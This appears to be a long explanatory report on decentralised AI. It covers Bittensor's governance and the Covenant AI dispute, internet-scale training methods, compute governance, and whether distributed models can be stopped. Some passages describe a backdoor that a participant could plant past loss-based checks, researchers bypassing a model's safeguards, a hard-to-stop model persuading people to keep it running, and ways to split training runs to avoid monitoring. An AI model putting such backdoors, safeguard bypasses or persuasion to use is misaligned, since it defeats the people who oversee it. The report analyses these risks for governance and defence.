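With 32 accounts, a change would take effect even if 16 voted against it and none voted in favour, because blocking it would take more than 50%. If 12 accounts never voted, opponents would need 17 of the other 20. They would have to find those votes within two days, although they could start looking while the Triumvirate was still deciding. Taostats' *Governance* (2026), an independent summary of the plan, calls this kind of automatic approval "Apathy".

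Automatic approval is useful because urgent security fixes could fail for lack of attention if every change needed a majority of active supporters. But it also counts silence as support for dangerous changes. A safer rule might approve security fixes automatically and require active approval for changes to who holds power, although somebody would then have to decide which changes count as security fixes.

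The Triumvirate would keep a veto over every proposal. Its members and the proposers would get their seats through the privileged procedure, so two of the three current members would have to approve any attempt to replace them. The review group could stop changes but not start them. Ordinary token holders, miners and users of the AI services would have no seats unless they also owned a leading subnet or had a very large stake. Someone could get several seats by splitting subnets or stake across accounts, since the limit of one seat applies to accounts, not people.

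### Has voting begun?

The new voting system doesn't seem to have been in operation by October 2026. A draft of the documentation, Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), described it as live from 24 June, but the page of 3 August states that the network still used the sudo account. The June text was probably an announcement written in advance. By October, the list of upgrades still did not show the voting system as installed or due next. The list may be incomplete, but Blockworks also found no voting component in the running software.

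Development had been under way for months. l0r1s's main proposal became part of the developers' test version on 9 June, but a separate proposal for one component was still awaiting approval in late June. An automated security review of that component in *pallet-referenda extracted from governance umbrella PR* (l0r1s, 2026) found that a failed submission could permanently use up one of the limited places for active proposals. Enough failures could prevent anyone from making new proposals. It is sensible to delay a system with such a fault, since a rushed vote could have been worse than no vote.

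But the delay leaves the same people in charge. In May, Steeves promised chain governance "this summer", according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* ("Const" is his nickname). Blockworks reports a later target of around December 2027 for full decentralisation. Bittensor also plans to let stakers choose the block producers within roughly a year, but gives no fixed date. Even with the voting code installed, the Triumvirate could approve changes alone until the review group has members.

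### The dispute with Covenant AI

In April 2026 Covenant AI, one of the largest developers on Bittensor, left the network. It had recently trained Covenant-72B, a language model built with computers that anyone could contribute. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralisation theatre" and claimed that Steeves had far more control than the public was led to believe. BTC-ECHO, a German news site, listed four specific charges:

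- someone had suspended the payment of new tokens to Covenant's subnets
- Covenant had lost its moderation rights
- Steeves's side had downgraded Covenant's infrastructure without its agreement
- visible sales of tokens during the conflict had put Covenant under economic pressure.

Steeves denied the accusations, and BTC-ECHO stressed that nobody had independently confirmed them at the time. TAO's price fell by about 18% that day, which shows that traders took the departure seriously but not that Dare was right.

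Bittensor's own documents support the general complaint better than the specific ones. They confirm that a few people control the software, that stakers have no vote, and that the network can switch off a subnet's share of new TAO. A subnet cut off this way still creates alpha for its participants but receives no new TAO for its trading pool. The documents don't show who suspended Covenant's payments or whether there was a good reason.

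Formally, Steeves could not have changed the chain's software alone, because that takes two Triumvirate keys. He had also left his post at the Opentensor Foundation two months before. Yet in May he presented the foundation's plan to close itself down, so his influence evidently did not depend on his job title. Outsiders can't tell how independent of him the key holders are, because the foundation hasn't named them. Naming them would have made Dare's accusation easier to test, and easier for Steeves to rebut.

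The other charges concern two kinds of power that the planned on-chain voting system would leave in place even if it worked perfectly. Moderators control a discussion forum, where people hear about proposals and organise against them. A large holder can push down a subnet's price by selling, which reduces the subnet's share of new TAO.

The dispute led to a rule change. BTC-ECHO reported that people close to Steeves had announced a model that would tie ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explained that this was part of the network by July. The new mechanism, called conviction, lets people who lock up tokens for long enough challenge a subnet's owner. In May the plan was to allow a takeover at 10% conviction in subnets more than a year old. An upgrade in August set the threshold at 18%, and the Triumvirate still controlled it. The mechanism gives participants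 a way to remove a bad owner, but it also lets wealthy holders take over a good owner's work.

### Do token votes spread power?

Bittensor's stakers can already vote in polls that Taostats runs outside the chain. Anyone with at least one TAO can propose a question, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's average holdings over 30 days. The polls can reveal discontent, but they are not binding. Even if they were, the record of DAOs with binding votes by token holders suggests that a small group would often still decide.

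Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, reported in 2022 that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across ten major DAOs. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) used the recorded votes and token balances of 21 DAOs and found that in most of them fewer than ten participants could form a majority. These figures count accounts, not people. Ownership can look more concentrated than it is when an exchange holds tokens for thousands of customers in one account, and less concentrated when one person has many accounts.

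*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) examined holders, delegates and votes in three large DAOs, Compound, Uniswap and ENS. It found that a small number of accounts held most of the voting power in each, but rarely overturned the outcome that smaller voters preferred. This is somewhat reassuring, although a powerful voter may not need to overturn a vote if people only propose what that voter will accept. Ordinary votes on fees and grants are also weak evidence of what large holders would do if a safety measure reduced the value of their tokens.

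Low turnout reduces the number of tokens needed to control a vote. In July 2024 a group of investors asked Compound, a lending service, to move about $24 million of its tokens into a fund the group had designed. The proposal passed by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000. Compound has 10 million tokens, so about 13% were used to vote and less than 7% were enough to pass the proposal. The group gave up the plan after negotiations, but only because other participants noticed and objected.

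Sometimes an attacker needs to hold the votes only briefly. In April 2022 someone borrowed enough money to obtain a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, another financial project, and approved a transfer of its funds to themselves. The loan lasted a single transaction, and the project lost about $180 million. Votes can also be rented. In 2025 a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to use 19.3 million votes in an Arbitrum DAO committee election. The tokens behind those votes were worth several million dollars.

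Bittensor's planned system would resist the Beanstalk attack fairly well. It awards the validators' seats by average stake and makes a new candidate wait about 30 days, so a momentary loan would not be enough to win a seat. Neither rule would stop someone from bribing people who already hold seats. Bribing the holders of 32 known accounts may even be easier than bribing thousands of voters, though the small group is also easier to watch.

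Other AI networks have also struggled to keep formal power in line with community votes. In 2024 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and began to merge their tokens. Holders of the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET tokens voted for the merger. In October 2025, however, the Ocean Protocol Foundation left the alliance by withdrawing its directors and resigning its membership. The former partners then argued publicly about Ocean's conversion and sale of tokens, and Ocean rejected the accusations. People had bought or exchanged tokens expecting the three projects to share one currency, but the foundation could leave without their approval.

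### Power without public duties

A network with a few people in charge is in some ways easier to make safe than one with nobody in charge. If a Bittensor subnet began paying for something dangerous, such as automated attacks on hospitals, the Triumvirate could pause the chain or change its rules. That would cut off new tokens, although the miners' computers could keep running. Regulators who believe that nobody controls the network might overlook this option.

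People with that much power over a company usually have corresponding duties. The signatories of the White House Accord, for example, have at least promised outside audits. Bittensor's key holders have made no comparable public commitment about when they would stop a dangerous subnet, who could ask them to, or how they would explain a refusal. Authorities could contact the Opentensor Foundation, which is a legal organisation, but it intends to dissolve. If it dissolves before a working replacement exists, outsiders may find it even harder to learn who holds the keys.

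Anyone who reads the technical pages can find out about the Triumvirate, so its control is not quite secret. But a user who hears only that the network is decentralised may assume that nobody could have prevented a harm when two people could have. This belief also helps the key holders if they would rather not intervene, because they can present inaction as respect for the community.

Spreading control would reduce the risk of misuse, but it could also slow the response to an emergency. The 2024 halt took about half an hour. Under the planned procedure, two Triumvirate members would have to approve a change, which would then wait at least a day unless 24 of 32 reviewers quickly voted for it. Block producers might still be able to stop the chain themselves, as they did in 2024, but that will be harder to organise once stakers choose them and they no longer all work for one foundation. Bittensor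 could write an emergency procedure with a strict time limit and a public report afterwards. It could also name its key holders now, since that requires no new software.

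## How powerful are models trained without a central developer?

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, on the Bittensor network before leaving it. The company published the results in March 2026 and described the project as the largest of its kind. The model does about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Training it took about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Slow internet connections used to be the main reason for such gaps, but engineers have found ways around much of that problem, and gathering enough processors is now the bigger obstacle.

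### Why training needs fast links

Developers train large models on thousands of processors at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of processors holds a full copy of the model and works through different text. After each batch of text, every group computes a change to each weight. The groups average these changes and all apply the result before starting the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would end up with different weights.

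Each exchange sends a list of numbers as long as the model, so connection speed matters a lot. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures. Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, and a signal takes a few microseconds to arrive. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less, and a signal takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to go there and back.

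Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, in the ordinary way over home connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of data between computers would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

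Ordinary training also stops whenever one participant fails, because the others have to wait. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model, even though its set of machines was stable. Volunteers come and go far more often. In a 40-day run that Avraham and colleagues organised, a machine left about every 95 minutes on average.

### How distant sites train together

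DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. One round goes as follows:

1. All sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site r trains on its own text for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. Each site works out its total change over those steps, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The sites average their changes and all update their weights to θ − α × (average change), where α sets the size of the step.

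DiLoCo also carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds' updates, which improves the result. With H = 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and its developers found only a small loss of quality.

Each message still contains a number for every weight. With SparseLoCo, the successor that Covenant AI used, each site divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds each change to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and adds 12 bits to identify the weight. A block then needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every change in full. For Covenant-72B, this reduces each message from about 290 gigabytes to about 2.

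The site saves the changes it doesn't send and adds 95% of them to the next round's changes. This lets small, persistent changes build up until they are large enough to send. Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 every round, and the site only sends changes above 0.7. The saved amount is 0.3 after one round and 0.585 after two. In the third round it reaches about 0.86, and the site sends it.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a model with 512 million weights, using eight sites. The last column gives the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, so lower is better.

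| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total per site | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3% of changes | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of changes | 163 | 5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

With the 3% setting, each site sent almost 900 times less data than in ordinary training, and the model was nearly as good. These results come from the method's own developers, who used a small model, but Covenant-72B later showed that the method also works on a model 140 times larger.

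Training a model across more sites is less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the amount of computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo also require every site to hold the whole model, which excludes most people. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is building a rival system, says that renting eight costs about $50 an hour and that almost nobody can join on such terms. At that price, the 17 or so participants contributing at any one time would together have paid a little under $2 million over roughly 90 days.

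The alternative is to split the model, so that each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Communication between computers is again the difficulty, but less so for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent but quadruples the computation, so the processors spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research used this approach in 2026 to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. The training run used 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics processors, and was 63% as efficient as a data centre with much better processors. The run was open to the public, but a program run by Pluralis admitted each new machine and assigned it a part of the model.

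### How good is Covenant-72B?

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with INTELLECT-1, the best-known earlier attempt at decentralised training, and with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. The computing figures are estimates from the usual rule of thumb.

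| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Fragments of text | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Computing (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
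| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 63.3% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is far better than INTELLECT-1 and roughly level with the two data-centre models, although it took less computing to train than either. Its lead on MMLU needs some caution, because its score was only 62.5% until the final phase of training. That phase used about 1% of the text, but of higher quality and including instructions, code and mathematics. The other scores in the table changed by less than a point. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their training text and methods, so the comparison suggests that training over the internet had a modest effect but can't isolate it.

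The models compared with Covenant-72B are old by the field's standards. LLaMA-2-70B was almost three years old when Covenant-72B came out, and LLM360 K2 dates from 2024. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, says that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

The coordination between the machines is more impressive. Each site trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging model updates, so the processors were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 was one-seventh of the size, yet its sites spent more than eight minutes exchanging data after every 38 minutes of training.

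Covenant-72B still had a central developer in some respects. Covenant AI's researchers chose the model's design and its training text. They also changed the settings twice during training, once when fewer people took part than expected and again when progress stalled. After the open training run, they trained a chat version themselves.

### How the network scored contributions

Anyone with the right hardware could join, so some participants might send useless or harmful changes, or copy someone else's to collect the tokens. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to guard against this. A validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's change, and gives a higher score the more the loss falls.

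Each participant has its own assigned text, which lets the validator catch copying. Suppose the loss starts at 2.000 on both the assigned text and other text. An honest participant's change might reduce it to 1.990 on the assigned text and 1.996 on the other text. If the change helps more on the other text, the participant probably didn't train on its assigned share, so it gets a negative score. The validator runs this test on only some participants each round, but it keeps a running ranking and makes quicker checks on everyone.

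Gauntlet accepted changes from an average of 17 of the about 24 participants active at a time, with a limit of 20. It also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate the averaged result.

These checks are a reasonable defence against laziness and crude sabotage, but the main score only measures how well the model predicts text. Someone could in principle train properly on the assigned text while also teaching the model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code after a certain phrase. The change might pass as long as the loss fell. The limit on large changes would slow this down, but Lidin and colleagues report no test of such an attack.

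They report no safety evaluation of the finished model either. They tested its knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests or how much its answers could help the person asking. The omission probably matters little at this level of ability, since people can already download more capable models. It would matter more if a network trained a model close to the frontier, because Gauntlet rewards better prediction whether or not anyone has tested if the model is dangerous.

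The run also depended on Cloudflare, a commercial company. Participants uploaded their changes to its cloud storage service, R2, and the validator and other participants downloaded them from there. This made contributions easy to check and let people work at different speeds, but it also meant that Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing accounts. The participants could have moved to another storage provider, though that would have taken time.

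### Could decentralised training catch up?

Training Covenant-72B took an estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The Covenant-72B figure comes from the usual rule, which multiplies the model's 72 billion parameters by its 1.1 trillion training tokens and then by six. The six counts two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

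In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough processors to keep growing this fast. Plenty of hardware exists, since the largest data centres hold less than 2% of all AI processors and many of the others may be idle at times. But owners have to be willing to lend or rent out their processors, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power earlier networks had attracted.

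Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, uses people's spare computing power to simulate proteins. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin attracts far more hardware because it pays miners. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining machines and buildings at about $30 billion. That sum could pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

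On this basis, decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks growth could remain fast for three to six years, although even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years if runs grew 20-fold each year. To grow further, a network would have to attract more hardware than Bitcoin has, while frontier runs also kept growing. If frontier runs grew fivefold every year from Grok 4's level, they would pass 10³⁰ FLOP by 2031, hundreds of times what a Bitcoin-sized network could supply at today's prices.

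Epoch AI therefore expects that decentralised projects will not catch up with the frontier this decade. Frontier companies are unlikely to join them, because they can afford more efficient data centres of their own. The forecast could be wrong if tokens funded training as well as they have funded Bitcoin, but even then decentralised projects would probably come close to the frontier only briefly.

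Better methods and cheaper processors let developers reproduce an older model's performance with much less computing. Epoch AI expects decentralised models to trail the frontier by less in ability than in computing, so a dangerous ability that appears at the frontier could reach them some years later.

### Larger models since March 2026

Several projects have since claimed bigger models, but more weights do not necessarily mean more training. Cruz reports that Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights, trained on only 1.1 billion fragments of text. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of the cost. By the usual rule, the run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. It was a test of the technology, and nobody expected it to produce a useful model.

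| Run | Weights | Computing (FLOP) | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 processors |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Macrocosmos, which rented 48 processors |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Pluralis and members of the public |

The start-up 0G Labs (2026) objected to the attention Covenant-72B received. It claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and announced in March 2026 that it was retraining the model in public. The company bases its claim to the record on the number of weights. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the developers of Chutes, a Bittensor subnet, demonstrated training with a 176-billion-weight model on four computers connected by the internet. *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit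 Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026) describes a much smaller run that they announced at a Bittensor conference in September, with 8 billion weights and a reported cost of $6,500.

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves rebuilt Covenant's former subnet as a competition called Teutonic. Participants download the current best model, train it however they like and submit the result. A submission replaces the current best model if it predicts a fresh sample of text better by a set margin, with high statistical confidence. Between June and August 2026, this happened 203 times in 2,163 contests. Each participant trains alone, which avoids the communication problem but also means that nobody knows how much computing went into the model.

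Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the winning model averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is about eight times larger. If the scores hold up, they would be a good example of methods improving faster than hardware. But nobody has independently reproduced them, and the developers haven't documented whether the training text contained the test questions. They also say they have documented no safety training. According to TAO Daily, Steeves had promised a model with a trillion weights, while Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion.

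### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now often follow it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Much of the computation is inference (generating the attempts), which one machine can do for a long time without exchanging data with the others.

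The attempts can also come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates old, so a slow connection does less harm. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Producing the attempts took four times as much computing as the training. Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised run of its kind as of December 2025. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, but Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes Grail, a platform for decentralised reinforcement learning.

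INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released. A decentralised group can therefore download the best open-weight model and improve it, without having to match a large company's pre-training. This makes Epoch AI's forecast about pre-training a poor guide to how powerful decentralised groups' models could become. The ability of these models would depend heavily on which models large companies choose to release.

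### Can governments still see large training runs?

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that officials can find the largest training runs because these need enormous data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, warned that this assumption might fail. If data centres had to check the identity of customers who rented computing power above a set limit, a developer could split the work so that each part stayed below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to dividing bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and suggests that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether developers could avoid monitoring by spreading out their hardware, and recommends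 ways to detect this.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, think fears about decentralised training are overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Governments could track these companies' purchases of processors, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. If cloud companies shared this information, they could also detect a customer who split a training run among them.

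Heim and Pilz add that spread-out data centres would need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables. SparseLoCo weakens this part of their argument, because Covenant AI needed only ordinary internet connections. Their argument about processors is stronger, because Covenant AI would have needed about 200 times as many machines to use 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, and someone would have had to buy or rent each of them. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it requires less communication, though researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how it will develop.

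For now, decentralised developers have no reason to evade compute thresholds. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's extra duties begin. Those duties would not apply to such a model even if officials knew about it, and this gap matters more as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

An open network is also hard to keep secret, since it has to advertise for participants. Covenant AI's training run left a public record on the Bittensor blockchain, from which Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participating accounts. Accounts can change owners, so the true number of participants may be higher, and the record does not show who they were. Officials could have followed the whole run as it happened, but to identify most of the participants they would probably have had to ask Covenant AI, Cloudflare or the companies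 that rented out the processors.

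## Can a model that nobody owns be stopped or corrected?

Detecting a model is of little use to officials unless somebody can also stop it. When one company runs a model on its own servers, stopping it can take less than five hours, as it did in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models worldwide for about 18 days.

### A central stop

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to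 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. By 9:59 pm, customers' programs that called either model got an error message directing them to an older model, according to the newsletter aicentral.

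The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

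On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites Reuters.

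The stop was quick and reversible, and the new classifier applied to every Fable user at once. It is less clear that the stop prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it points to a limit of central control. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, and an order to Anthropic has no effect on copies of them.

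### Published weights

A developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. A model the size of Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It fits on an ordinary external drive and downloads in a little over an hour at 300 megabits per second. The copy then runs without any contact with the developer.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

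Withdrawing a dangerous ability is just as hard. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous ability have no reason to install it. They can also remove safeguards from a safe version by training it further. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives this danger as a reason for not letting anyone have the full weights.

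The permanence has some advantages for users. A foreign company that relied on Fable lost access to it overnight in June, but would have kept an open-weight model running on its own machines. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

### A network of complete copies

Every participant in Covenant-72B's training run had to hold the whole model. Whoever controls the payments in such a network can end the joint training, but each participant still has the model as it stood after the last exchange. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If each of 20 participants had an independent 5% chance of keeping and sharing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would is about 64%.

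Corrections can spread faster in a decentralised network than with published weights, because the network's machines already fetch updates regularly. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates about every 21 minutes. A correction the network accepted could have reached all the active machines in that time, but anyone who had left or refused the update would have kept the old version.

### Splitting the model

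Alexander Long, of the start-up Pluralis Research, proposes to avoid these complete copies through Protocol Learning, which splits the model's layers among the participants, as in the Pluralis-8B run. People who contribute computing power receive a share in the model, in the form of transferable credentials to use it. The credentials would be worth little if someone could collect the whole model and run it more cheaply in a data centre. Long therefore wants the model to be "unextractable", meaning that nobody can take a working copy out of the network for less than it would cost to train a new one.

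Splitting a model among participants is not enough to prevent one of them from obtaining all of it, because an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by regularly changing the parts so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

Suppose one machine multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply it by 12. The network picks a random number, say 3, then multiplies the first multiplier by it and divides the second by it, giving 18 and 2/3. Later it picks 5 and does the same, giving 90 and 2/15. Each pair still multiplies to 12. But an attacker who took 18 from the first machine and later took 2/15 from the second would get 2.4 instead, and the stolen model would not work.

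The real method does this with matrices (grids of numbers). If V holds the last weights of one part and U the first weights of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The product is unchanged because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. The machines then delete T.

In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Repairing a set of mismatched parts took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. These results are promising, but Long and colleagues simulated the network on a single machine, and the protection weakens if a large share of the participants are dishonest.

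The method also makes the model harder to oversee. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help anyone who wants to host a harmful service. They suggest having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and keep public logs.

| | Who could halt all use? | Who could withdraw a dangerous ability? | Who would receive a correction? |
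|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a company's servers | The company | The company | Every user |
| Published weights | Nobody | Nobody, once others have copies | Users who choose to install it |
| Network of complete copies | Nobody, although key holders may be able to end the shared service | Participants acting together, but only in the shared version | Machines that accept the update |
| Split model, as Long proposes | Enough participants acting together | Participants who agree to retrain or filter it | Every user, if the network adopts it |

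Nobody could keep using an old version of a split model, because nobody would have a complete copy. In this respect, a split model is more like a company's service than like published weights.

### The no-off problem

A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but under Protocol Learning the model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online. Long therefore thinks stopping it would require all the participants to leave within a short time. They may be reluctant because a capable model would earn them money, and newcomers would also have to turn down the chance to replace them. A model that was good at influencing people might persuade them to contribute more computers. Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal, although he expects decentralisation to reduce the danger from AI overall.

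Stopping the model might take fewer people than Long suggests, because the model fails if every copy of any one part is lost. If a model were split into seven parts, with ten copies of each on 70 machines, it would fail if the ten machines holding the same part went offline together. But Long and colleagues want the network to assign parts at random without revealing who has which, so an outsider wouldn't know which ten to target. The table shows what would happen if machines left independently and nobody replaced them.

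| Chance that each machine leaves | Chance that the model stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 95% |

Persuading half the participants to leave would therefore almost certainly fail to stop the model. Even if it did stop, it could restart if someone had saved a compatible copy of the missing part.

Long offers one emergency measure, which he calls a model derailment attack. A network may check only some contributions and require each participant to put down a deposit, which it destroys if it catches them cheating. Outsiders who thought a training run was dangerous could join repeatedly, submit harmful changes and accept losing some deposits. If the network checked one contribution in ten and the deposit was $1,000, a thousand harmful contributions would cost them about $100,000.

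A government could easily afford that, but it would be an unreliable way to stop a model. It could spoil training but would not affect a model that no longer accepts changes. Vandals and competitors could use it too, so developers have good reason to prevent it. Long acknowledges that if networks learn to check all the work efficiently, physical measures such as disrupting communications may be the only option left.

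He also expects participants to govern the model together and to know how it was trained. This could help them notice a problem and agree on how to fix it. It would help less if they knew the model was dangerous but kept running it because it paid well.

For now, Pluralis can stop its own training runs. On 19 May 2026, Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard for Pluralis-8B showed the company operating 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. If Pluralis had switched off its machines, the run would probably have collapsed. The company's gatekeeper program could also have turned away any replacements.

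Pluralis also seems to have been able to assemble a complete model, even though no contributor needed to have one. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that, in an earlier run, the company saved the weights of every part so that it could restart training or move the model to ordinary software. Pluralis also hosted the saved copies for Pluralis-8B.

This may change as the technology develops. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a test in September 2026 with a 13-billion-weight model, in which machines passed results directly to one another instead of through central coordinators. If Pluralis also removed its gatekeeper and supplied little of the hardware, the no-off problem would become much less hypothetical.

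### Does expensive hardware solve the problem?

Kryś and colleagues object that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its abilities on a large scale, because serving many users takes data-centre hardware that most people can't afford. Authorities could therefore still limit a dangerous open-weight model by cutting off access to that hardware.

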